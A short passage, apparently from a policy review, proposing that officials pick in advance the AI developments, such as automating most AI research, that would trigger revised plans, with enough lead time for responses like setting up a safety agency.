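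For decisions that can wait, the review proposes choosing in advance which developments should prompt a change of plan. Its examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume long timelines. An official using these triggers doesn't need to trust anyone's forecast of when AGI will arrive, but does need reliable measurements from inside AI companies. The triggers also have to come early enough to leave time for a working response. If a new safety agency takes three years to set up, a trigger two years before AGI is too late.
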